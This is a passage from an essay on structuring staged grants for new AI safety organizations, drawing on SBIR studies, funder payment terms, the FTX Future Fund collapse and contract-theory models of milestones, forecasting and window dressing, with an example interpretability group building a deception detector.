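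Howell had good reasons for not recommending this. The prospect of Phase 2 attracts applicants to Phase 1, and Phase 2 pays for later work that may lead to sales more than to patents. The Phase 2 estimates are also less reliable, because each competition had too few applicants to compare near-winners with near-losers. If officials picked the better firms, however, Phase 2 should have looked more effective than it was.

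Some of the best firms did not apply for Phase 2. About 37% of Phase 1 winners did not apply, and 19% of those had raised venture capital within two years, compared with 8% of the firms that did apply. Some had sold too much of the company to remain eligible, and others thought the paperwork was not worth it once they had private money. An AI safety charity has fewer other sources of funding, but a demanding second application could still drive away founders with good job offers from AI companies.

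These results support making modest early grants to young organizations. They are a poor guide to the size of the first tranche, because most SBIR applicants did not depend on the award to stay open. The 19% rise in employment came to 6.7 people on average, which implies that the average firm already had about 35 staff. A Phase 1 award would support the example organization's two founders for less than four months. The payment dates would suit it even less. The first stage of work lasted only nine months, but Phase 2 money arrived in two halves, roughly two and three years after the Phase 1 award, so a group with no other income would have closed while waiting.

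A small first award does not guarantee results either. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of this and later research, reports that the Air Force's conventional SBIR competitions, which specified the technology in detail, had no measurable effect on winners, while competitions that let firms propose their own ideas did have one. Howell and J. David Brown also found that small firms used part of their awards to pay long-serving employees, apparently because the firms had held down wages early on and promised more later. A charity could likewise promise recruits a pay rise after the gate, but this would make them depend even more on the funder's decision.

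Researchers seem to care more about a grant's size than its length. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), 4,175 American professors considered hypothetical grants with randomly chosen sums and lengths. In one exercise, each professor saw a grant of two to five years and a longer one of six to ten years, and stated the sum that would make the longer one equally attractive. On average, they would give up about $57,000, or 7.3% of the grant, for an extra year. They valued a 1% increase in money about three and a half times as much as a 1% increase in time.

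In another exercise, the professors chose the two most important changes that a grant would let them make in their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to pursue risky projects. Longer grants and larger grants each reduced the emphasis on speed. However, changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

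Founders of a new organization have less job security than professors without tenure, so lengthening their grant by a few months may not make them bolder. But the professors' answers probably understate how much founders value time, because most professors still receive a university salary when a grant ends, while a founder's salary ends with the grant. The answers also don't show how much grant money a researcher would give up to avoid a gate, because in the exercise about trading money for time, the donor handed over all the money at once and varied only the deadline for spending it.

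### Payment in arrears

A funder that pays in arrears takes almost no risk with its money. The Alignment Project, a £15 million fund led by AISI for research on keeping AI systems under human control, pays its grants in arrears. These grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients report and are paid monthly, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

DSIT, the government department to which AISI belongs, sets the payment terms in its standard grant agreement for the projects it funds itself. The recipient must pay its costs in full before claiming them. It claims by the tenth working day of the following month, and the department pays within 30 days of approving the claim.

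A recipient claims its January costs by about 14 February. Even if the department approves the claim that day, the money may not arrive until the middle of March. By then the recipient has also paid for February and half of March, so it has covered about two and a half months of costs from its own funds. For the example organization, that is $100,000 at the opening rate of spending and $200,000 after the hires. The sum is a little lower if most of the costs are salaries due at the end of the month, and a month's costs higher if approval takes a month.

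AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, case by case. A $100,000 advance would cover the example organization's first six months, but by the middle of month 9 it would need $200,000. The organization would need the department's consent to borrow the difference in connection with the grant.

The agreement provides no wind-down reserve. The recipient can't keep unspent money without permission, and the department accepts no liability for the cost of ending employees' contracts. Either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. This is about six weeks, half the notice period in the example. AISI can also reduce or end a grant after a review. A new organization would therefore need other donors to provide both its working cash and its reserve.

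A university can usually carry these costs. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows for matching independent researchers with a host organization that administers the grant, which may also help very small teams. The same document recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly. One applicant objected that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit, and AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable. That helps with the start date, but six months is still a short period of work to offer a new hire.

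AISI has already eased the payment terms of a separate grant scheme, its Challenge Fund. The fund originally paid only when a project was complete. Three months after the launch, following comments from potential applicants, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organizations. For a six-month project at the example's opening rate, the change cuts the cash a grantee needs from at least $240,000 to about $100,000. Many two-person groups don't have $100,000 either. A philanthropic funder could solve this by advancing the money, to be repaid when AISI pays the last claim.

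### If the funder fails or changes its mind

A grantee waiting for a second payment also depends on the funder still having the money, and still wanting to spend it, when that payment is due. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had supported AI safety among other causes. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's team resigned and apologized in an open letter for "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). The fund could not pay these grants, however well the grantees had done. Days later, the status of all its grants was still unclear, according to a second Fortune report (2022).

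Grantees could also lose money they had already received, because FTX's bankruptcy estate sought to recover past grants for creditors. GiveWell, a charity that directs donations to other charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and passed it on in May 2022. Two years later, it returned $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds so that the final recipients would not face claims. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, announced after settlement proceedings that it had returned everything it received from FTX. Effective Ventures returned about $4.2 million, according to the UK charity regulator's account, quoted in a forum post by habryka.

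Few funders will fail as FTX did. Many more will change their priorities, lose a major donor or replace the grant officer who believed in the project. A funder that merely changes its mind can't normally take back money it has paid, so the size of the first tranche matters a great deal to the founders. If the example organization's funder withdrew at the end of month 6, the founders' position would depend heavily on how it had been paying them:

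| Payment arrangement | Cash left from the grant | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million at the start | $960,000 | 12 months with the two hires |
| $640,000 first tranche | $400,000 | 5 months with the two hires |
| $440,000 first tranche, hires waiting | $200,000 | 5 months for the founders alone |
| Monthly payment in arrears | None; the funder owes about $80,000 | No time without other money |
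| Payment on completion | None; the funder owes $240,000 | No time without other money |

A legally binding promise of the second tranche protects the grantee if the funder changes its mind, but gives little protection if the funder is insolvent. Depositing the money with a fiscal sponsor, with written conditions for its release, offers better protection, although a bankruptcy estate may pursue that money too. Whatever the agreement, the founders should not take on a lease or a computing contract that outlasts the cash they hold. They also have good reason to look for a second funder well before the gate, since the labs in Tham and colleagues' data that kept their staff when a payment came late were those with more than one grant.

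## Choosing milestones when research cannot be judged early

If the funder of the example organization decides at the end of month 8, it will have about six months of work to look at. The grant agreement has to specify what that work should include, although nobody can tell that early whether the research will matter. From here on, the example organization does interpretability research, which tries to explain how the numbers inside an AI model produce its answers. Its founders believe that a detector trained on a model's internal activity can identify when the model gives a false answer despite having the information to give a true one. AI companies could use such a detector to catch deceptive models if it works on models other than the ones the founders developed it on.

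### Six kinds of milestone

Hiring is a fairly good milestone for a new group. A signed employment contract is hard to fake, and it shows that the founders can persuade someone with other options to join them. A funder learns little about the research from it, though. Founders may also hire a weaker candidate to meet the deadline, and a good organization may miss it because its preferred candidate has a long notice period.

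A publication shows that the group can finish a piece of work and, if a conference has accepted it, that a few reviewers found no fatal flaw. Acceptance can take about three months. For example, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, took submissions for its 2027 meeting until 2 November 2026 and promised decisions by 1 February 2027. To have a paper accepted by the end of month 6 on that timetable, a group would have to finish it by the end of month 3, and the submission deadline would have to fall at about that time. A group can post a preprint without waiting, but no reviewers will have checked it.

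Anyone can check that software or a dataset exists and works. A release is progress for a group that plans to supply tools, but it may not show that a group with a scientific claim to test has made any progress on testing it. AI coding tools have also made polished releases easy to produce.

Use by outsiders is stronger evidence, because they have spent their own time on the work. A named research team that relied on the tool in its own project is better evidence than a download count, which is easy to inflate. However, most good organizations will have no such users after six months.

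A milestone can require founders to run an experiment that could refute their founding idea and to report the result, whatever it is. The experiment tests both the plan and the founders' willingness to put it at risk. They can rig it by choosing an easy test, unless they have to describe the test before running it. A good organization should seldom miss this milestone, since meeting it doesn't depend on the result.

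Named experts can notice things that no list included, such as intelligent handling of a failed experiment. Open Philanthropy relied on outside reviewers when it assessed MIRI's research. Founders will find it hard to mislead experts the funder has chosen. But in a small field the experts may be the founders' friends or rivals, and they can undervalue an unusual approach because it doesn't suit their tastes.

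| Milestone at month 6 | What it reveals | How easily founders could fake it | How often a good organization would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | Ability to recruit | Hard to fake, but easy to meet with weaker candidates | Sometimes |
| Accepted publication | Ability to finish work that satisfies reviewers | Increasingly easy | Usually |
| Software or dataset | Ability to build and release something | Easy | Seldom |
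| Use by others | Value to people outside the group | Easy for counts, hard for named users | Usually |
| Experiment that could refute the idea | Whether the plan deserves more money | Easy if founders choose the test afterwards, hard if they fix it in advance | Seldom, if any result counts |
| Judgement by named experts | Quality of reasoning and of unfinished work | Hard if the funder picks the experts | Sometimes, and more often if the approach is unusual |

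The ratings in the last two columns are judgements, and they would change for another kind of group. An organization that runs training courses, for example, could reasonably expect to have users within six months.

### What a published paper still shows

Publications used to be the natural milestone for a research group because writing a good paper took skill and months of work. That is much less true now. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Feige's *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) observes that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, is becoming more frequent.

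A paper may be correct and useful but reveal little about the people named on it. This matters more to a seed funder than to a journal, because the funder is mostly paying for what the founders will do next.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, its committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without a limit. It introduced a limit of five submissions per author, but STOC still lists 1,665 submissions. Two founders could have submitted ten papers under that rule. According to the STOC committee, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

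STOC's other new rules are meant to hold authors accountable for their papers. Authors must give their names, make the paper public and disclose any substantive use of AI. They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. A funder can do something similar with little effort by asking founders to explain their main result live and take questions, which a recorded video does not allow.

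Machine learning conferences, where an interpretability group is more likely to publish, have similar problems. NeurIPS (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view. It flagged every passage in 273 of them (28.2%). NeurIPS takes this as a sign of substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not proof that AI wrote all of it. Reviewing has suffered too, with one AI conference in 2025 finding that 21% of its peer reviews were probably AI-generated, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

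New groups also face an obstacle at ICLR, which limits submissions of papers with no reviewer among their authors. The year before, it rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though it said many of the papers without one were excellent. Founders without an academic network may well have no reviewer among their co-authors.

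In the earlier example, 70% of good organizations and 30% of poor ones passed the milestone, so a pass raised the chance that an organization was good from 40% to 61%. If AI tools double the pass rate of poor organizations to 60%, a pass raises that chance only to 44%, and the milestone is hardly worth the founders' time.

### Testing the assumption most likely to sink the plan

A milestone is useful to the extent that its result could change the funder's decision. Suppose the interpretability plan needs three things to succeed: the founders can recruit (90% likely), they can get enough computing power (95%), and the detector works on unfamiliar models (50%). If these are independent, the plan has about a 43% chance of success.

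A perfect test of recruitment would stop the second tranche of $560,000 in 10% of cases, saving $56,000 on average. A perfect test of the detector would stop it in half of all cases, saving $280,000 on average. Recruitment is easier to write into a contract, but testing it would mostly confirm what the funder already believed.

Founders often prefer to start with the parts of a plan they know they can do, such as building software or surveying the field, and leave the decisive experiment until they have more staff. A funder can ask them at the start which single assumption would make them abandon the plan if it proved false, and then ask for the cheapest test of it. If no full test fits into six months, a smaller one may still be informative. For example, founders developing a detector might try it on one unfamiliar model instead of five.

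If the founders lose their salaries when an experiment fails, however, they have an incentive to choose an easy test or keep adjusting the detector until it seems to work. A negative result from a well-run experiment should therefore count as meeting the milestone. The founders have done the work the first tranche paid for, other researchers can avoid repeating the failed approach, and the funder has learned that this team can give up a favourite idea.

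"Well-run" needs a definition, or a careless group could claim a pass for a botched experiment. Before running the experiment, the founders should have written down the test and the result that would refute their idea. They should show that the detector works on the models they developed it on, since otherwise a programming error might explain its failure on others. They should also compare it with a simple alternative, such as asking another AI model to read the answers and guess which are false. If the detector can't beat that alternative, that is an important finding, even if the detector's accuracy looks impressive.

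Counting a negative result as a pass gives up some of the $280,000 saving, because the money funds a revised plan instead of going back to the funder. But a team that has cleanly disproved its first idea may well have more than the 14% chance of success with its second that is needed to justify paying the second tranche. A funder with doubts could first pay $240,000 to cover three months, while the team writes up the result and proposes something else.

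### Paying for progress that only the researcher can see

The founders will know whether the detector is working long before the funder does. Economists have asked what a funder should do in this situation, and whether it should consider the researcher's own reports at all.

*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a project that needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. The funder can see only the second. The researcher can secretly divert the money, for example to a pet project outside the grant.

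Suppose the funder sets a single deadline for a project that needs two breakthroughs. If breakthroughs come once every six months on average, the chance of making both in the last month is about 1%, compared with 15% for making one. A researcher who still needs both by then will "run out of steam", as Green and Taylor put it, and spend the remaining money on something else. An earlier deadline for the first breakthrough, which is roughly what a milestone is, doesn't solve the problem, because the funder can't check whether the breakthrough happened. A researcher with nothing to show would report one just before the date.

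The best contract in the model has a soft deadline. Until the deadline, the funder guarantees the money and requires no reports. At the deadline, the funder asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. A researcher who says yes gets a short, fixed period to finish. Otherwise, the researcher goes on probation, during which the money continues but the funder may end the project at random at any moment. If the researcher reports the breakthrough during probation, they get the same short period to finish.

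A researcher without a breakthrough gains nothing by lying, because the short period leaves too little time to make two. A researcher who has made the first prefers the short period to the risk of sudden closure. In the model, the average time before closure on probation equals the length of the short period, so if that period is four months, the funder closes about 22% of the projects on probation each month. Green and Taylor's key result is that an unverifiable report is still useful to the funder if claiming progress also means accepting a firm final deadline.

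Green and Taylor also find that a small reporting burden, such as some paperwork, helps the funder by making false claims less attractive. Making the first stage somewhat harder than the second also helps, which is another reason to test the riskiest assumption early, but making it much too hard does harm. Funders are unlikely to end grants by lottery, but Green and Taylor suggest that the vague penalties for late reports at American research agencies work in a similar way. A funder could get some of the same effect by extending a late project one month at a time.

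In their model, everyone knows from the start that the project is worth finishing. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, instead assumes that the project may be good or poor and that at first nobody knows which. Each period of work can bring a success, which everyone sees and which ends the contract. It can also bring a finding, such as a promising test result, which only the researcher sees and which occurs only if the project is good.

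If the funder could see findings, it would offer a larger bonus for success before a finding than after it, because a researcher who knows that the project is good needs less encouragement. In Li's worked example, the bonus drops from 3.68 to 2, where 1 is the researcher's cost of working for one period. If findings were private, a researcher with good news would keep quiet and go on working for the larger bonus. To get an early report, the funder would have to make reporting as rewarding as silence, so it would save nothing by learning of the finding early.

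Li's main result is that the funder loses nothing by ignoring the reports and setting bonuses by date alone. In the example, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods, and 2 in every later period. After the third period, a researcher without a finding gives up, because a bonus of 2 is too small to justify continuing a doubtful project, while a researcher with a finding carries on. Requiring proof would stop researchers from faking findings but not from hiding them, so it would not improve the contract.

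Funders of staged grants may do better to fix the size of the second tranche at the start. If they cut later payments because the early work went well, founders have a reason to hold back good news. Li notes that the US National Institutes of Health uses annual reports to decide whether a project continues, but generally sets the amount for each year when it makes the award.

Li also considers findings that show a project is poor. If the researcher can prove such a finding, and further work on a poor project would be wasteful, the funder can pay for the proof directly. In Li's worked example, a good project has a one in two chance of success per period and a poor one has a one in ten chance. If a poor project also had a one in five chance per period of yielding proof of its own failure, Li's formula would give the researcher 2 for a success and about 4.4 for the proof. The second payment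 is larger because a researcher on a poor project rarely earns the first and would otherwise be working at a loss. This is a more formal version of the case for counting a negative result as a pass.

Both models assume a final success that everyone can recognize and the funder can reward, which a safety grant lacks. They also assume that researchers respond only to money. The models are therefore better guides to the form of an agreement than to its numbers. They differ on reports, partly because Green and Taylor's researcher benefits from the money even when the project makes no progress, and Li's does not. Founders on a salary are closer to Green and Taylor's researcher. It seems reasonable to ask founders for a progress report at a known date, as Green and Taylor would, and to fix the sums in advance, as Li would.

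### How well funders predict what grantees will do

To set a fixed milestone, a funder has to predict what a good organization will have done by a certain date. Open Philanthropy has tested its staff on similar predictions. When recommending a grant, staff could record a few forecasts with probabilities and dates, such as a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts within three months. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews the results. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 743 true or false.

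Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The staff scored 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

A forecaster can do badly on this measure through poor calibration or poor resolution. Calibration is poor if, for example, events given a 70% chance do not happen about 70% of the time. The staff were well calibrated, with miscalibration adding only 0.004 to their score. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. To calculate it, Prieto grouped forecasts by stated probability, compared how often the events in each group happened with the overall average, and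 averaged the squared differences. The staff's resolution was 0.037, on a scale that runs from 0 to 0.25 when about half of all events happen, as they did here.

That is about as good as sorting the events into two equal piles and finding that 69% happened in one and 31% in the other. Prieto gives one possible explanation, which came from a colleague. Good calibration requires only knowing how little one knows, but good resolution requires research, and staff wrote most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

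Forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them, too few to show much on their own. There are also signs of wider overconfidence. In the comments on the forum version of the review, Open Philanthropy reported a further analysis in which a 10-point rise in stated confidence went with a rise of roughly 8 to 10 points in how often the predicted events happened.

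These figures cover all of Open Philanthropy's work, including farm animal welfare, not new AI safety groups in particular. Staff chose which events to predict and usually scored their own forecasts. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many because the grant was still running, and these may differ from the scored ones. Staff also had little reason to record forecasts about near-certain events, so the events they chose may have been unusually hard to predict.

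Still, these results are a reason to be careful with binding conditions. About half of the events did not happen, and surely not every missed forecast meant that the grantee was poor. In the example, a binding milestone needs good organizations to pass at least 83% of the time. Judging by how few of these forecasts exceeded 90%, a funder can seldom be confident of that in advance. It should either choose events that depend almost entirely on the founders' own effort or not let one missed event decide the outcome.

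### Forecasts in place of conditions

Forecasts can replace most contractual conditions. Before the first payment, the funder and the founders each write down the chance that certain events will happen by month 6. If the founders put 90% on a hire and the funder puts 50%, they can discuss the difference while the plan is still easy to change. When deciding on the next payment, the funder compares the forecasts with what happened, but no single event triggers or blocks the payment.

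The funder should estimate both how likely each event is if the organization is good and how likely it is if the organization is poor. Suppose it thinks that 85% of good organizations and 60% of poor ones would sign a recruit by month 6. Missing that target lowers the chance that the organization is good from 40% to 20%, which is still above the 14% needed to continue. Suppose it also thinks that 90% of good organizations and 40% of poor ones would have run the experiment that could refute their idea. Failing to run it lowers the chance from 40% to 10%, which is below the threshold. The funder can therefore see before it signs anything that the second event matters more. It should not simply multiply the effects of several misses, since one founder's illness could explain them all.

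In a talk the same month as the review, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Staff who choose and score their own forecasts can unintentionally make themselves look accurate. Outside scorers would help, but Prieto expected them to raise confidentiality problems, lack background knowledge and strain relations with grantees. A colleague who did not recommend the grant could score the forecasts with less difficulty. Prieto also pointed out that an event's probability is unrelated to its importance, so a funder can predict many trivial things correctly and still make bad grants.

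A forecast does not oblige the funder to pay, so founders will still want the agreement to guarantee the second tranche if the organization meets one or two conditions. If it does not meet them, the forecasts help the funder decide what to do.

### Two milestone lists for month 6

A busy funder might write the following milestones for the interpretability group. Each sounds reasonable, but together they would cut off funding for many good organizations.

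| Bad milestone | Why it belongs on the bad list |
|---|---|
| Two papers accepted at major conferences | The founders would have to finish both by about month 3, and AI tools make a paper weaker evidence of their ability |
| Four staff in post | The budget pays for the two recruits only from month 7, so the group would fail by following its own plan |
| A software toolkit with 500 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Stars are easy to buy, and a toolkit is of little use if the detector fails |
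| The detector identifies false answers with 90% accuracy | A negative result would count as a failure, and the founders could reach 90% by choosing easy questions |
| A signed partnership with an AI company | The company's lawyers may take longer than six months, however good the research |
| Satisfactory progress | Neither side knows what it means, so the founders cannot plan around it |

A better list has five items. The percentages are guesses at what share of good and poor organizations would pass each one, and the funder should replace them with its own estimates.

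1. By the end of month 2, the founders write down the decisive test, naming two unfamiliar models, the simple alternative they will compare the detector with, and the result that would refute their idea (95% of good organizations, 70% of poor ones). This is easy to pass, but without it the founders could choose the test after seeing the results.

2. By the end of month 6, they have run that test and reported the result, whatever it is (90% and 40%). This tests the assumption most likely to sink the plan, and it depends mainly on the founders' own work.

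3. A researcher named in the agreement reruns the main experiment from the founders' code and gets the same answer (85% and 40%). It is an early form of use by others that does not require the group to be well known. The funder should pay for the researcher's time.

4. At least one of the two recruits has signed a contract to start in month 7 (85% and 60%). Asking for one instead of two allows for a candidate who backs out. The item is on the list because the second period's budget depends on a larger team.

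5. Two experts, named at the start, read the results and question both founders for an hour, and at least one recommends further funding (90% and 45%). They can recognize good work that the other items missed, and they will soon notice if the founders do not understand a paper or an experiment that AI produced for them.

Requiring all five would be a mistake. If the items are independent, only 56% of good organizations would pass every one. In the example, at least 76% would have to pass to justify a binding gate, even if every poor organization failed.

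The funder could instead promise the second tranche to any organization that meets items 2 and 5. On the same assumptions, 81% of good organizations and 18% of poor ones would meet both, and an organization that did so would have a 75% chance of being good. One that missed either item would have about a 13% chance, just below the 14% needed to continue. The assumptions are too rough for such a small difference to settle the question, so the funder should look at the other three items and ask the founders what happened before deciding.

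## Whether milestones reward shallow work that is easy to show

The worry about milestones is that, over many choices, they shift effort away from work the funder can't see. Suppose a founder in the interpretability group has a free week, and could either tidy the code so that an outsider can rerun an experiment or try to work out why the detector fails on one odd class of answers. The funder can check the tidy code at month 6, but probably can't check the work on the detector, even if that work would have mattered more. If the next payment depends on what the funder can check, the founder has a reason to tidy the code.

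### Two tasks, one of them measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave this worry its standard mathematical form. In one of its examples, critics of paying teachers by test scores said that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer sees a noisy measure of the first task and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured work. The worker does some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, as a conscientious teacher would. The best bonus is then

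α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more tiring one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure.

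The numerator matters most here. Each extra hour of measured work displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ hours of unmeasured work, so the employer gains B₁ but loses that fraction of B₂. The denominator reduces the bonus further, because a noisy measure makes part of the worker's pay depend on chance.

Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. With C₁₁ and C₂₂ equal to 1, C₁₂ equal to 0.5, and rσ² equal to 1 for the noisy measure, the best bonuses are:

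| Value of an extra hour of unmeasured work | Best bonus per hour with a noisy measure | Best bonus per hour with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $57 | $100 |
| $100 | $29 | $50 |
| $200 | $0 | $0 |
| $300 | −$29 | −$50 |

When the unmeasured work is worth twice as much as the measured work, the best bonus is zero even if the measure is perfect. A funder can't solve this problem by writing more precise milestones, because they still wouldn't reward the work they leave out.

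Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. Time spent on one is taken from the other, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time would then draw all of the builder's effort toward speed, so the owner should pay a fixed price. Research may be similar when its value depends entirely on whether someone has thought hard about the central idea.

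Unlike the bonus in the model, a milestone pays only once, so founders who are sure of passing gain nothing from doing more measured work. The damage therefore depends largely on how much time the milestones take. Two founders have about 52 weeks of work between them in six months. If the milestones need 10 of those weeks, the founders have 42 left for whatever they think is most important, but if the milestones need 45, they have only seven. Founders who are unsure of passing will also keep adding measured work to improve their chances, because with $560,000 at stake they will want to be very sure.

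One remedy in the model is for an employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to use strong incentives only for the first. A funder could adapt this by making only part of the later money conditional. In the example organization, keeping the founders working alone from month 9 to month 18 would cost $400,000, at $40,000 a month. Three months' notice for the recruits and their computing would add $120,000. The reserve already covers $240,000 of this total, so the funder would need to guarantee another $280,000, half of what it had planned to hold back. Only the larger team would then depend on passing the gate, and the founders could keep thinking about the problem either way.

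### Why an early test favours familiar methods

Milestones can also discourage risky research when the funder measures the right thing but measures it too soon. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a researcher who works for two periods and can succeed or fail in each. A conventional method has a known chance of success, p. A new method has a lower expected chance, q, on its first trial, but after one success its expected chance rises to q′, which is higher than p. Ignoring pay and effort, trying the new method first is worthwhile if

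q ≥ p − p(q′ − p)/(1 + q′ − p)

Suppose a researcher has two periods to work in and a conventional method that succeeds half the time. A new method is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or useless, never succeeding. Its first trial therefore has a 40% chance of success, and a success proves that the method is good. Using the conventional method in both periods produces one success on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the conventional one if it fails, produces 1.02. Trying the new method is slightly better because the result helps the researcher choose which method to use in the second period.

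If the funder stops after a failure in the first period, the conventional method gives 0.75 expected successes and the new one only 0.72. A researcher who cares only about producing successes would therefore switch to the conventional method because of the stopping rule. To be worthwhile, the new method now needs about a 42% chance of success in the first trial, up from about 38%.

When Manso adds pay and effort to the model, the best contract for encouraging exploration offers no reward for success in the first period but pays for success in the second, even if the researcher failed at first. In some cases it also pays for early failure, which can be a sign that the researcher tried something new. A researcher who recovers from a failure earns more than one whose early success does not last.

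This contract requires a commitment covering both periods. Manso proves that a series of short contracts cannot reproduce it, and sometimes cannot encourage exploration at all. If a researcher who does no real work succeeds 20% of the time in the example above, short contracts cannot encourage exploration whenever the new method takes at least 86% as much effort as the conventional one. Founders on short grants with no promised renewal are in the same position as a researcher on short contracts, which counts against such grants. A staged grant that promises the second tranche on stated conditions comes closer to Manso's contract, provided the conditions allow for failure.

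In Manso's model, the threat of closure can help when researchers find the new method easy or enjoyable enough, because the main danger is then that they will do little work of any kind. Founders who left good jobs to pursue an unusual idea may well enjoy exploring it, so they may need less protection from closure than the researcher in the example. Manso also finds that timely feedback is essential for exploration, which is a reason to keep check-ins even where funding gates would do harm.

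### Dressing up results before a gate

Founders can also make poor work look better than it is. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, show that an investor's option to abandon a company gives the founder a reason to improve its short-term appearance, which they call window dressing. Their solution is a security that the investor can convert into a large share of the company. If the founder makes the company look too good, the investor is more likely to convert, and the founder loses much of the ownership. A grant gives the funder nothing to convert, so it lacks this deterrent.

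Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, studies a different remedy, a payment to founders who lose their position. In the model, a capable founder always produces a good interim signal, and a less capable one does so only by window dressing. The chance that window dressing succeeds is

m = (1 − a)(B + Y − E)/k

Here *a* is the chance that the founder is capable, *B* is the personal value of staying in charge, *Y* is the founder's pay after staying on and failing, *E* is the exit payment, and *k* reflects the cost of window dressing.

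Suppose there is a 40% chance that the founder is capable, there is no pay after failure, and the cost k equals B. Without an exit payment, 60% of weak founders pass, and only 53% of those who pass are capable. An exit payment worth half of B reduces the share of weak founders who pass to 30% and raises the share of passing founders who are capable to 69%. A payment equal to B removes the reason for window dressing.

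Founders with little money of their own often can't offer investors a contract with a generous exit payment, because too little would remain for the investors' return. Laux therefore expects window dressing to be worst in the companies where staging would be most useful. The model also predicts more of it in fields such as AI, where outsiders find performance hard to judge. A grant funder can afford an exit payment more easily because it needs no financial return. The wind-down reserve already serves this purpose if it covers the founders' notice pay. But a very large payment might lead founders to put less effort into succeeding.

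Economists disagree about whether staging makes window dressing worse overall. Yung (2019), in *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing*, finds that staging can lead to more or less manipulation than paying the full amount at once, and that manipulation in early rounds tends to persist into later ones. A funder that accepts an inflated result at month 6 may therefore make it harder for the founders to be candid at month 15.

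Milestones can also change how much risk founders take. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (Wang, 2026) models a start-up whose progress tends to rise but fluctuates randomly. The founder chooses among activities that differ in speed, risk and cost, and receives a reward if progress reaches the milestone but nothing if it falls to a lower limit.

The best strategy depends on the distance between the two limits. Suppose the reward is worth $560,000 to the founder, and the most cost-effective activity costs $40,000 per unit of progress. If the limits are less than 14 units apart ($560,000 divided by $40,000), a founder near failure should choose safer activities, even expensive ones. If they are farther apart, that founder should take more risk, because a slow and steady recovery would cost too much. A very distant milestone may therefore encourage a struggling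 group to gamble on a spectacular result.

Wang's model can't show whether milestones displace deeper work, because only the milestone has value in the model. It also assumes that founders bear the costs themselves, whereas a grant pays most of them. The model is more useful as a warning about overly ambitious milestones than as evidence about shallow research.

### A lemonade stand with a gate

In the experiment closest to a funding gate, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), people ran an imaginary lemonade stand on a computer for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best strategy was to move to the school and change the recipe and price, but a player who moved would probably earn less at first.

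Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. In two of them, the game ended after ten periods for anyone whose profits had not reached 800 francs, the game's currency. In one of these two schemes, players stopped this way received 250 francs, or $2.50. Players earned an average of $24 for the session.

| Pay scheme | People | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Ended at the best location |
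|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | Just over 80% |
| The same, with a gate after period 10 | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a gate and an exit payment | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Adding the gate cut exploration from 82% of early choices to 47%, about the same as when people earned a share of all profits from the start. The exit payment restored some of the lost exploration. After the experiment, players said the threat of an early end had made them concentrate on the business district.

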